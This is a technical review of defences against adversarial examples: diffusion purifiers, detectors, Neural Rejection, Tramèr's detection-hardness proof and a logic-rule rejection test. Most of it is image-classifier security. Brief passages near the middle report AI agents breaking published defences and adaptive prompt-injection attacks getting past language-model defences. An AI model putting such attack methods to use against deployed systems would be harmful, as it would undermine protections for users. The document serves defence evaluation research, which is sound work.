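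DiffPure did far better than earlier defences under AutoAttack and under BPDA combined with EOT. The adaptive attacks in its evaluation used gradients computed through the whole purification process. The DiffPure paper noted that the method was too slow for real-time use and could not handle attacks that change an image's colours.

Testing such a purifier takes a lot of computation. With 100 denoising steps, 20 random draws for each gradient and 200 attack steps, an attack on one image must run the denoiser 400,000 times and compute gradients through every run. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), general attack frameworks failed on diffusion purifiers because of unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness, whereas an attack built for these purifiers succeeded.

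Using BPDA to save computation can give misleading results. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers alter clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression changed them little, but diffusion purifiers changed them substantially, so BPDA's assumption that the image stays the same failed. A diffusion purifier that withstands BPDA may therefore still be vulnerable to an attack with accurate gradients. The comparison also found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation.

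*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much computation it can take to attack a purifier. One attack, which used a trained substitute for the purifier, took about 2,000 hours of processor time for only 100 images. Another computed exact gradients through a weaker purifier with just nine denoising steps. It started from 64 correctly classified images and ran for two days on two processors, reducing the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or nine images. Some of the errors may have been unrelated to the attack, because a randomised purifier sometimes spoils an image that it handled correctly before.

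Newer work tests purifiers more carefully, though often on few images. *NADD* (2026) averages each gradient over 20 random draws and reports robust accuracy on 512 images. With that many images, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier to avoid the problem of randomness and gives the attacker the random seed. It reports better robustness than existing purifiers, but its main attack still uses an approximate gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks that use accurate gradients.

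*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) also checks its own attack, on images of web pages that an AI agent reads before making a decision. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages, with one restart, lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one diffusion purifier and by 15 for another, so the original attack had stopped too early against the second purifier. A perturbation budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every page plain grey, but at that budget the agent's accuracy on ten pages was 30% with one purifier and 35% with the other. A stronger attack probably exists, judging by the warning signs above, although ten pages are too few to be sure.

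### The reject option and ten detectors

A classifier with a reject option returns either a class or a rejection, usually written ⊥. Most compute a score for how unusual the input is and reject it if the score passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the classifier rejects more attacks but also more unaltered inputs. Rejecting an unaltered input is a false positive, and failing to detect an attack is a false negative.

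Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some used a second network trained to recognise adversarial examples. Others applied statistical tests to the pixels or to the network's inner layers, or checked whether the label stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed. Six detectors did much worse than reported even against an attacker who did not know about them, mainly because their developers had tested them with weak attacks. One detection network had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images.

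All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. For detectors that use a second network, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". If $Z_i$ are the classifier's logits and $D$ is the detector's output, positive for a suspected attack, the extra class has the logit

$$Z_{\text{adv}} = (D + 1)\,\max_i Z_i.$$

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 8. If $D$ is 0.5, the extra logit is 12 and the input counts as adversarial, but if $D$ is −0.5, the extra logit is 4 and the ordinary label stands. An attack that makes the target class's logit higher than all the others, including the extra one, evades both the classifier and the detector.

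The table gives the average L2 perturbation that the attack needed with and without five of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random changes to the network (dropout) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
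| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

People begin to notice perturbations of about 3.7 on MNIST, so the last two detectors provided some protection there. Dropout switches off random units and checks whether the predictions still agree. On CIFAR-10, it increased the perturbation about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still invisible.

The dropout detector also shows how easily a weak adaptive attack can make a detector seem more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner first used the same kind of merged function as before, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then changed the objective so that many randomly altered copies of the network all had to predict the target class, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

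Another detector relied on the finding that adversarial examples vary in directions in which natural images hardly vary. This was a quirk of MNIST, where those directions mostly correspond to pixels near the border, which are nearly always black in real digits and slightly brighter after an attack. An attacker can avoid changing those pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, this measure showed no detectable difference between clean images and adversarial examples.

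Keeping the detector secret provides little protection. When the attacker trained a copy of the "extra class" detector on different data, attacks computed on the copy fooled the original 98% of the time. They needed perturbations only 4% larger than those the same kind of attack needed on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property intrinsically distinguishes adversarial examples from ordinary images. The proposal to look for contradictions among labels in effect suggests a new candidate for such a property.

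### Neural Rejection

The kernel density detector in the table measures how close an image is to the training images of its predicted class, using the activity $h$ of the network's last hidden layer:

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class $t$, and the detector rejects inputs for which $K$ is too low. It failed on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher value of $K$ than the original images.

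Neural Rejection also measures distance in the last hidden layer, but builds the measurement into the classifier. *FADER* (2020) describes both methods within one framework. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, developed Neural Rejection for the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise household objects. The name comes from Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. It works as follows:

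1. The network processes the image, and the defence reads off the activity $z$ of a late layer. For the iCub, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. For each class $k$, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel computes the score
$$s_k(z) = \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \|z - z_i\|^2} + b_k.$$
The $z_i$ are stored training examples. The weight $a_i$ is positive if the example belongs to class $k$ and negative otherwise.
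3. The defence finds the class with the highest score.
4. If that score is above a threshold, the defence returns the class. Otherwise it rejects the image.

The exponential shrinks quickly with distance, so an input far from all the stored examples gets a score of about $b_k$ for each class $k$. In an invented example, the "cat" machine has one stored cat with weight 1.5 and one stored dog with weight −1.5, with γ = 1 and b = −0.4. An image at distance 0.3 from the cat and 2 from the dog scores 1.37 − 0.03 − 0.4 = 0.94. An image at distance 2 from the cat and 3 from the dog scores about −0.37. If the "dog" machine has the opposite weights and the same b, its score for that second image is about −0.43. With a threshold of zero, the defence accepts the first image as a cat and rejects the second. A linear classifier's score, by contrast, can keep growing as the input moves away from the data.

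Melis and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples by where they fall in the feature space. Some fall in sparsely populated regions, where the original classifier gives a confident label despite having no training data nearby. Neural Rejection can catch these. Others fall among the training examples of the wrong class. Changing the final classifier cannot help with these, because their features are the same as those of a real member of that class.

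Their measurements explain why attacks can reach the wrong class so easily. They altered images by an L2 distance of 10 in pixel values and measured how far the features moved. Random noise moved them by 0.022 on average, and adversarial perturbations by 2.386, about a hundred times as far. With small budgets, the attacked images tended to land in empty regions of the feature space, and Neural Rejection did well. Larger budgets pushed them into the target class's region, even though, as *Wild Patterns* points out, the images still looked nothing like the target.

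Sotgiu and colleagues tried to make this harder with Deep Neural Rejection, which trains an RBF machine on each of several layers and combines their scores with another. Their attack knows about the rejection mechanism. It minimises

$$s_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y,\, \perp} s_j(x'),$$

the score of the true class minus the best score among the wrong classes, leaving out rejection. Raising a wrong class's score brings the image closer to that class's training data, so it also tends to lift the score above the threshold. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack fell more slowly with either rejection method than without one. The version with several layers did slightly better than Neural Rejection, but both failed at larger budgets.

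Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold so that both defences rejected 10% of unaltered images, and they counted these rejections as errors. Under attack, they counted every rejection as correct. An image that the defence always rejects therefore changes from an error to a success as soon as an attacker alters it, even by a negligible amount. This can raise accuracy by up to ten percentage points without any gain in robustness.

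### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time does not matter, a defence that may reject attacked images instead of labelling them correctly can withstand perturbations at most twice as large.

The theorem counts a detector as robust on an image $x$ at distance ε if it gives $x$ the correct label $y$ and, for every input within ε of $x$, either returns $y$ or rejects. Any such detector can serve to build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat{x}$, the classifier does the following:

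1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If there is none, it guesses.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every image on which the detector is robust at distance ε. To prove it, take such an image $x$ and let the attacker move it to $\hat{x}$, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find another input $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

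$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector accepts $x'$ and is robust at distance ε, so its label for $x'$ must also be $y$. The classifier is therefore right in every case.

A one-pixel image shows why the budget is halved. Suppose the detector returns "cat" for values from 0.47 to 0.53, rejects values between 0.53 and 0.60, and returns "dog" above 0.60. The original image is a cat at 0.50, so the detector is robust to increases of up to 0.10. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.55, the classifier searches from 0.50 to 0.60 and finds only "cat". If the attacker could move it to 0.56, the search would extend to 0.61 and might return "dog". The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

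Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. If the classifier is certified, the check can be done efficiently by rejecting every input that it cannot certify. Published certificates fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had a certified accuracy of 39% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

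The search in the second step is far too slow for a deep network, so the theorem does not provide a practical defence, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector has a robust accuracy of 75% at budget ε, it can be turned into a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at ε/2, without any further training data. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper reported only separate error rates, he subtracted the false positives, false negatives and ordinary classification errors from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this gave 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The table lists five of the claims, in percent, alongside the best robust classifiers he compared them with.

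| Dataset and detector's budget | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any then known. In the table, only the fourth claim was low enough not to imply this. Either the developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification, or their figures were wrong. Tramèr thinks the second is far more likely, since most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers had already broken several of the detectors.

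The proof doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies both to Neural Rejection and to a test based on logical rules. The RobustBench record for classification on CIFAR-10 has risen since 2021 and is now 75.28% at 8/255. Claiming a higher robust accuracy for a rejection method at 16/255 therefore still implies a new record for classification.

The check has limits. The theorem requires the detector to handle every perturbation within the budget, so a high score against transfer attacks alone is not suspicious, although it is little evidence of robustness to stronger attackers. The proof also does not cover sticker attacks when a sticker's size is measured, as it usually is, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, because that measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Finally, the implied classifier needs enormous computation, and more computation might conceivably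 make robust classification easier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness that way and that a shortage of data seems to be the main obstacle. Bartoldson and colleagues have since shown that more computation helps, but they used it to train larger networks on more images, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses it only to search around each input after training.

### Adaptive attacks as the standard test

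Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that every proposed defence needs an adaptive attack, designed after the developers have fixed all the details of the defence. If the developers then change the defence, they have to attack the new version too. When they use several attacks, they should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, averaging the results gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

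Combined defences still need this test. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked several combinations of detectors, including one based on feature squeezing, which simplifies the image in various ways and checks whether the network's output changes. Small perturbations defeated all the combinations, which were not much stronger than their individual parts.

By 2020 most developers accepted that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but they often failed to do this well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tuned to its target defence.

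In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break defences against adversarial examples. They counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An AI agent has to get each defence running, make it differentiable, check the gradient with FGSM and then build a multi-step attack. A defence counts as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean inputs.

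Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations running, made 22 of them differentiable and broke 11. It also broke 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real implementations. When gradients were masked, the agents never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions it did not have. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

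In *Claudini* (2026), agents went beyond applying known attacks and devised algorithms against language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods, although the agents did much worse without earlier methods to build on. Defences for language models also do worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Five of the defences blocked nearly all of the fixed attacks on one agent, but adaptive attacks got through four of those five.

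## Turning logical rules into a rejection test

Melacci and colleagues treat contradictions among predicted labels as a sign of attack. They convert each rule about the classes into a formula that measures how strongly a set of scores breaks it. They use the total over all the rules first to train the classifier and later to decide which inputs to reject. The original version covered only multi-label classifiers, and the journal version extended the method to classifiers that show the user a single label.

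### From rules to formulas

The method builds on a framework called learning from constraints. As *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, the developer writes what is known about a task as a set of constraints, and training searches for the functions that best satisfy them. Here the functions are the outputs of a multi-label classifier, which uses a sigmoid to turn each class's logit into a separate score between 0 and 1. Melacci and colleagues treat each score as the degree to which a statement such as "this is a cat" is true.

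They write the rules in first-order logic, which can express statements about every possible input, such as "for every image, if it shows a cat, it shows an animal". In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, so the rule has no defined value when "cat" scores 0.9 and "animal" scores 0.4. Fuzzy logic allows values between true and false, and replaces "and" with a function called a t-norm. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the standard conditions for a t-norm $T(a, b)$: the order and grouping of its inputs make no difference, its value never falls when an input rises, and $T(1, a) = a$.

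The product t-norm, which Melacci and colleagues use, multiplies the two values, so $T(a, b) = ab$. "Not A" becomes $1 - a$. These two operations are enough to convert the other logical connectives. "A and B imply C" fails only when A and B are true and C is false, so its degree of truth is

$$1 - ab(1 - c),$$

and the penalty for breaking it is $ab(1 - c)$. "A or B" fails only when both are false, so its penalty is $(1-a)(1-b)$. A penalty of 0 means that the scores satisfy the rule fully, and 1 means that they break it completely.

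One rule in the experiments is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird. If "flies" scores 0.9, "lays eggs" 0.8 and "bird" 0.3, the penalty is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If "bird" rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.04.

Suppose each class appears in the rule only once, and the classifier draws each label independently at random, with the score as its probability. The penalty given by the product is then the probability that the labels break the rule. Real labels are not independent, so this is only an aid to interpreting the penalty.

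According to *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), t-norms were already the common way to train networks on logical rules. Different t-norms give different results for uncertain predictions. The table shows the penalty for breaking "every cat is an animal" under three of them. Given two values $a$ and $b$, the minimum t-norm is the smaller of the two, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm is $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$.

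| Cat score | Animal score | Product | Minimum | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0 |

All three heavily penalise the clear contradiction in the first row. The product and the minimum also penalise hesitation, whereas the Łukasiewicz version penalises only a cat score higher than the animal score. The Łukasiewicz version provides no gradient for half of all possible pairs of scores, which makes it harder to train with, although it might seem better for detecting contradictions. Van Krieken and colleagues found many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, to be highly unsuitable for training networks. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they convert the rules, but they tested only the product.

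### The constraint loss

The constraint loss of an input $x$ is the weighted sum of its penalties:

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_h \mu_h\, \hat\varphi_h(f(x)),$$

where $\hat\varphi_h$ is the penalty for rule $h$ and $\mu_h$ is the weight of that rule. If every weight is 1, the constraint loss is the number of rules that independently drawn labels would break on average.

During training, the constraint loss is added to the ordinary loss on labelled images:

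$$\min_W \Big[ L_{\text{labelled}}(W) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{x \in Z} \varphi(x) \Big].$$

$W$ stands for the network's weights, $Z$ for the set of training images and λ for the importance of the rules. The second term needs no labels. If an unlabelled photograph scores 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", the penalty is 0.42, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

The rules are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. In ANIMALS, the collection with seven main animal classes, Melacci and colleagues kept labels for only 30% of the training images and hid 90% of the yes-or-no labels on those, so a labelled image was left with about three of its 33 labels. If every image had all its labels, the rules would add nothing to training, because the labels would already satisfy them, but the rules could still be used for the rejection test.

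These are soft constraints, so the network can break them but is penalised when it does. *Asynchronous Distributed Learning from Constraints* (2019) contrasts them with hard constraints, which the solution must satisfy. The value of λ determines how closely the predictions follow the rules. The table gives the average constraint loss on clean test images for networks in which only the last layer was trained on the new task. PASCAL-Part is a collection of photographs with labels for objects and their parts, such as "motorbike" and "wheel".

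| Collection | No rules in training | λ chosen for best performance | Larger λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 0.58 | 0.21 (λ = 0.01) | 0.20 (λ = 1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.44 | 1.04 (λ = 3) | 0.73 (λ = 10) |
| PASCAL-Part | 2.73 | 1.74 (λ = 0.1) | 0.74 (λ = 1) |

Training with the rules made the predictions more consistent on images the networks had not seen. The figures can't be compared between collections, because each has its own rules.

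The wording of a rule affects the loss. "Exactly one of these classes applies" can be written as a single formula that lists every permitted case, or as separate rules that require at least one class to apply and each class to exclude all the others. The two versions are logically equivalent, but for two classes that both score 0.9, the single formula gives a penalty of 0.83 and the separate rules give a total of 1.63. Melacci and colleagues used the single formula for ANIMALS, but split it into separate rules for the 100 main classes of CIFAR-100 because they found the single formula hard to balance against the loss on the labels.

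### Choosing the threshold

The classifier rejects an input if

$$\varphi(x) > \tau.$$

Melacci and colleagues set the rejection threshold τ using validation images, which are unaltered images of the same kind as the training images. Training directly reduces the constraint loss on the training images, so using them would underestimate the loss on ordinary inputs. In the experiments, they chose τ so that the classifier rejected at most 10% of the validation images. ANIMALS has 1,244 of these, so no more than 124 could have a constraint loss above τ. Computing the loss doesn't require labels, so a developer could also set τ with unlabelled images.

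τ depends on how high the loss usually is on clean images, so a loss above τ does not mean that the labels break any particular rule.

This matters most when there are many rules, because small penalties accumulate. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier gives the correct main class a score of 0.95 and each of the other 99 a score of 0.01. The rule that the correct class excludes the others gets a penalty of 0.95 × (1 − 0.99⁹⁹), or 0.60. The same rules for the other 99 classes add almost 1.0 more. With unit weights, the total is about 1.6, although the prediction is clear and correct. A complete violation of one further rule would add only 1, which might not stand out.

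Melacci and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by setting a separate threshold for each rule, with lower thresholds for more important rules. They also plan a model that learns from the individual penalties when to reject an input.

### Four rules worked through

Melacci and colleagues illustrate the method with four classes and four rules. The penalties follow from the product t-norm, and each class name in them stands for that class's score.

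| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Every cat is an animal | cat × (1 − animal) |
| Every motorbike is a vehicle | motorbike × (1 − vehicle) |
| No vehicle is an animal | vehicle × animal |
| At least one label applies | (1 − cat)(1 − animal)(1 − motorbike)(1 − vehicle) |

The next table applies them to six invented predictions, with every rule weighted 1 and τ = 0.3. The scores are listed in the order cat, animal, motorbike, vehicle, and the four penalties in the order of the rules above.

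| Prediction | Scores | Penalties | Constraint loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean motorbike | 0.02, 0.03, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.019, 0.029, 0.029, 0.001 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| Crude fake cat | 0.90, 0.10, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.810, 0.005, 0.090, 0.009 | 0.91 | Rejected |
| Fake cat, still a vehicle | 0.90, 0.95, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.045, 0.005, 0.855, 0.000 | 0.91 | Rejected |
| Coherent fake cat | 0.90, 0.95, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.045, 0.048, 0.038, 0.005 | 0.14 | Accepted |
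| No label | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.048, 0.048, 0.003, 0.815 | 0.91 | Rejected |
| Hesitant clean cat | 0.60, 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.120, 0.090, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.35 | Rejected |

In the crude fake cat, the attack on the motorbike has changed only the scores for "cat" and "motorbike", which badly violates the first rule. In the third prediction, the score for "animal" has also risen, but the score for "vehicle" is still high, so the classifier rejects the input under the third rule. The coherent fake cat's four scores are consistent with one another, so the classifier accepts it, with a loss not much higher than that of the clean motorbike.

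The cat image with moderate scores shows that the test also measures uncertainty. A cut-off of 0.5 would give it the labels "cat" and "animal", which are correct and break no rule, but the scores still produce small penalties that together exceed the rejection threshold.

Four yes-or-no labels have 16 possible combinations, and the rules permit only four: "animal" alone, "cat" with "animal", "vehicle" alone, and "motorbike" with "vehicle". The test would therefore usually reject an attack that set the labels at random. But an attacker who starts with a motorbike can target three other permitted combinations, and one of them requires removing just one label. If the motorbike score falls to 0.05 and the other scores stay the same, the constraint loss is still 0.08. The classifier now reports a vehicle but no motorbike, which is consistent with every rule.

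The rules for CIFAR-100 are much more restrictive. Every image belongs to exactly one of 100 main classes and to the matching one of 20 broader classes, such as "aquatic mammals", so only 100 of the 2¹²⁰ possible label combinations are consistent. But the hierarchy provides no protection against confusing members of the same group. Beavers and dolphins are both aquatic mammals, so an attacker who wants a beaver classified as a dolphin only has to change those two main labels.

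### Rules satisfied by default

An if-then rule holds whenever its premise is false. For example, any image without the label "cat" satisfies the rule "every cat is an animal", whatever the image shows. Logicians call such a rule vacuously satisfied.

The first three penalties for the "no label" prediction add up to only 0.10, so without the fourth rule the classifier would accept an image in which it had recognised nothing.

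Training can also produce vacuously satisfied rules. *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints* (2024) points out that each rule's penalty has a separate minimum for every combination of labels that makes the rule true. If "cat" scores 0.9 and "animal" 0.1 on an unlabelled photograph, lowering "cat" reduces the penalty just as fast as raising "animal". Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of an object that scores 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black". Training on the rule that all ravens are black could change these scores to 0.3 and 1, satisfying the rule partly by lowering the network's confidence that the object is a raven.

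Melacci and colleagues therefore recommend larger weights for rules that require some label to be present. In their experiments, they gave the rule requiring a main class a weight of 10 and every other rule a weight of 1. For ANIMALS, the rule with weight 10 required exactly one main class to apply.

The larger weight makes it harder to satisfy the rules by predicting nothing, but it also makes the test more like an ordinary confidence check. If the fourth rule in the worked example had a weight of 10, the hesitant cat's loss would rise from 0.35 to 0.94, while the coherent fake cat's would rise only from 0.14 to 0.18. Adversarial examples often receive very confident labels, so a test that mainly penalises low confidence could reject many unaltered inputs and miss strong attacks.

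The direction of the rules also matters. The ANIMALS collection has 16 if-then rules, adapted from a textbook example by Patrick Winston, and most of them infer a kind of animal from its traits. For instance, a bird that is a good flier is an albatross. Suppose an attacker changes the prediction from albatross to ostrich, lowering "albatross" to 0.05 but leaving "bird" at 0.95 and "good flier" at 0.90. This rule then has a penalty of 0.81. If the perturbation also lowers "good flier" to 0.10, the penalty falls to 0.09.

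No rule in the collection goes in the other direction, from "ostrich" to "bird" or "feathers". The two remaining rules require exactly one main class and at least one auxiliary class. An image labelled only "ostrich" and "hoofs" would therefore satisfy all 18 rules. Adding the rules "every ostrich is a bird" and "no bird has hoofs" would exclude it. The protection depends on which true statements the developer includes as rules.

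The form of a rule's conclusion also affects how easily an attacker can satisfy the rule. One PASCAL-Part rule requires a motorbike to have a visible wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle, so any one of the four parts is enough. A rule requiring all four would be harder to satisfy, but it would be false for many real photographs because some of the parts are hidden.

### Why a contradiction might reveal an attack

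Melacci and colleagues call the constraint loss a "natural criterion" for finding adversarial examples. Their argument has three premises:

1. On images like the training images, the predictions obey the rules, because training penalises violations there.
2. Elsewhere nothing enforces the rules, so the predictions are more likely to break them.
3. An attack moves an image away from the kind of data on which the network was trained.

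If all three hold, attacked images should tend to have a higher constraint loss than clean ones, and a threshold on that loss can separate many of them.

The first premise is easy to check by measuring the loss on clean images not used for training. The averages for the three collections show that it holds to different degrees.

The second premise is that a network that isn't forced to obey the rules will actually break them. One reason to expect this is that feature space contains empty regions, which Neural Rejection is designed to detect. Sotgiu, a co-author of the method, points out in his thesis that a classifier can assign these regions to nearly any class without affecting its training loss. In the example, 12 of the 16 possible combinations of the four outputs break a rule, so if the outputs behaved like independent coin flips in such a region, they would break a rule three quarters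 of the time. But the outputs are not independent, because they share most of the network's layers, and the true share could be much lower.

The third premise is the weakest, because adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold or contain real patterns of the wrong class may not produce contradictory labels.

The test should also give some protection when a consistent wrong answer exists, because moving from one consistent set of labels to another usually takes the scores through an inconsistent region. Halfway between the clean motorbike and the coherent fake cat, all four scores are close to 0.5 and the constraint loss is about 0.80. An attack that stops as soon as "cat" overtakes "motorbike" would be rejected. The attacker has to keep going until "animal" rises and "vehicle" falls far enough, which may require a larger perturbation.

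How often each rule helps depends on the shape of the regions that the network assigns to each class. Melacci and colleagues describe two cases. If the regions extend far beyond the data, as the results on overconfident ReLU networks suggest, they overlap where the rules don't allow it, and attacks tend to produce forbidden combinations of labels. If each region fits tightly around its training data, most of the space has no label, and attacks tend to end up there. Most rejections then come from the rule that at least one label must apply. Melacci and colleagues consider the first case more likely in practice and call the second ideal and extreme.

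The method does not require developers to generate attacks during training, so it is not tied to one norm or perturbation budget, and they can combine it with adversarial training. It also adds almost no computation. Developers convert the rules only once, and one pass through the network provides all the scores. The computation for checking grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules, but even the exclusivity rules for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 take only about ten thousand multiplications, while ResNet50, the network in the experiments, takes billions to process an ordinary photograph.

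Melacci and colleagues claim "no additional training cost" for the rejection test, which is fair for a multi-label classifier that already predicts all the classes in the rules, since the test works even on a network trained without the rules. The claim doesn't cover the work of writing the rules or the inconvenience to users of having up to about 10% of ordinary inputs rejected. Experts can probably write a few general rules faster than they can label thousands of images, but some tasks have no useful rules.

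### Pairing

The test fails if the predictions obey the rules just as well near the training data as on it. Melacci and colleagues call this pairing, and they measure it by comparing two averages:

$$\zeta = \left|\, \bar\varphi(H) - \bar\varphi(L) \,\right|.$$

$\bar\varphi(L)$ is the average constraint loss on the training data $L$, and $\bar\varphi(H)$ is the average on a set of points $H$ spread evenly around the region the data occupy. The classes are strongly paired if ζ is close to zero. For example, averages of 0.10 on the data and 0.12 around it would leave almost no gap in which to set a threshold, whereas 0.10 and 0.80 would leave a wide one.

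Pairing contradicts the second premise, because the labels still satisfy the rules after the attack moves the input away from the data on which those rules hold. A network could easily develop this behaviour, because a consistent answer is often the simplest one to compute. If it recognises "animal" largely by the features it uses for "cat", anything that raises one score will raise the other. When Melacci and colleagues inspected successful attacks on CIFAR-100, they found that a wrong main class often came with its matching broader class.

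Hard constraints produce the most extreme form. In *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, Teso (2019) imagines a system that reads two handwritten digits from 1 to 4 under the constraint that they add up to 5. The images show a 1 and a 4. The network gives the first image a 90% probability of being a 1 and 10% of being a 2. It can barely read the second image, so it gives each digit about 25%, with 4 slightly ahead. The system answers (1, 4) with or without the constraint, but the constraint raises the probability of that answer from about 23% to about 90%.

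An attacker now perturbs only the first image and swaps its two probabilities, so that 2 has 90%. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4). One digit is wrong, but a rejection test would catch the error because the sum is 6 instead of 5. With the rule built in, the system has to choose a pair that adds up to 5, and it answers (2, 3) with a probability of about 90%. Both digits are wrong, but the answer satisfies the rule. The constraint loss of such a system is always zero, so it cannot be used to detect the attack.

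Soft constraints reduce this danger because they act only on the training images, and the network can still break them on other inputs. Ordinary sigmoid outputs also help because they do not force any relationship between the classes. A softmax would force the probabilities to add up to 1 and could not leave an input without a label.

A larger λ lowers the constraint loss on clean images, which allows a lower threshold and makes the test more sensitive. But a network that has learned the rules thoroughly may also follow them on nearby images, including attacked ones, which would make the test less sensitive. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger for a given network.

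The measure ζ is an imperfect guide to security because it averages the loss over evenly spread points, whereas an attacker looks for the most useful one. If 95% of the surrounding points had a loss of 0.9 and the other 5% a loss of 0.1, the average would be 0.86, and the classes would not count as strongly paired. An attacker who could find one of the low-loss points would still get past the test. Even a careful sample of nearby points could miss them, since random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. A large ζ is therefore only weak evidence that the test will withstand a determined attacker, although a ζ near zero is good evidence that it will fail.

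### Hidden auxiliary classes

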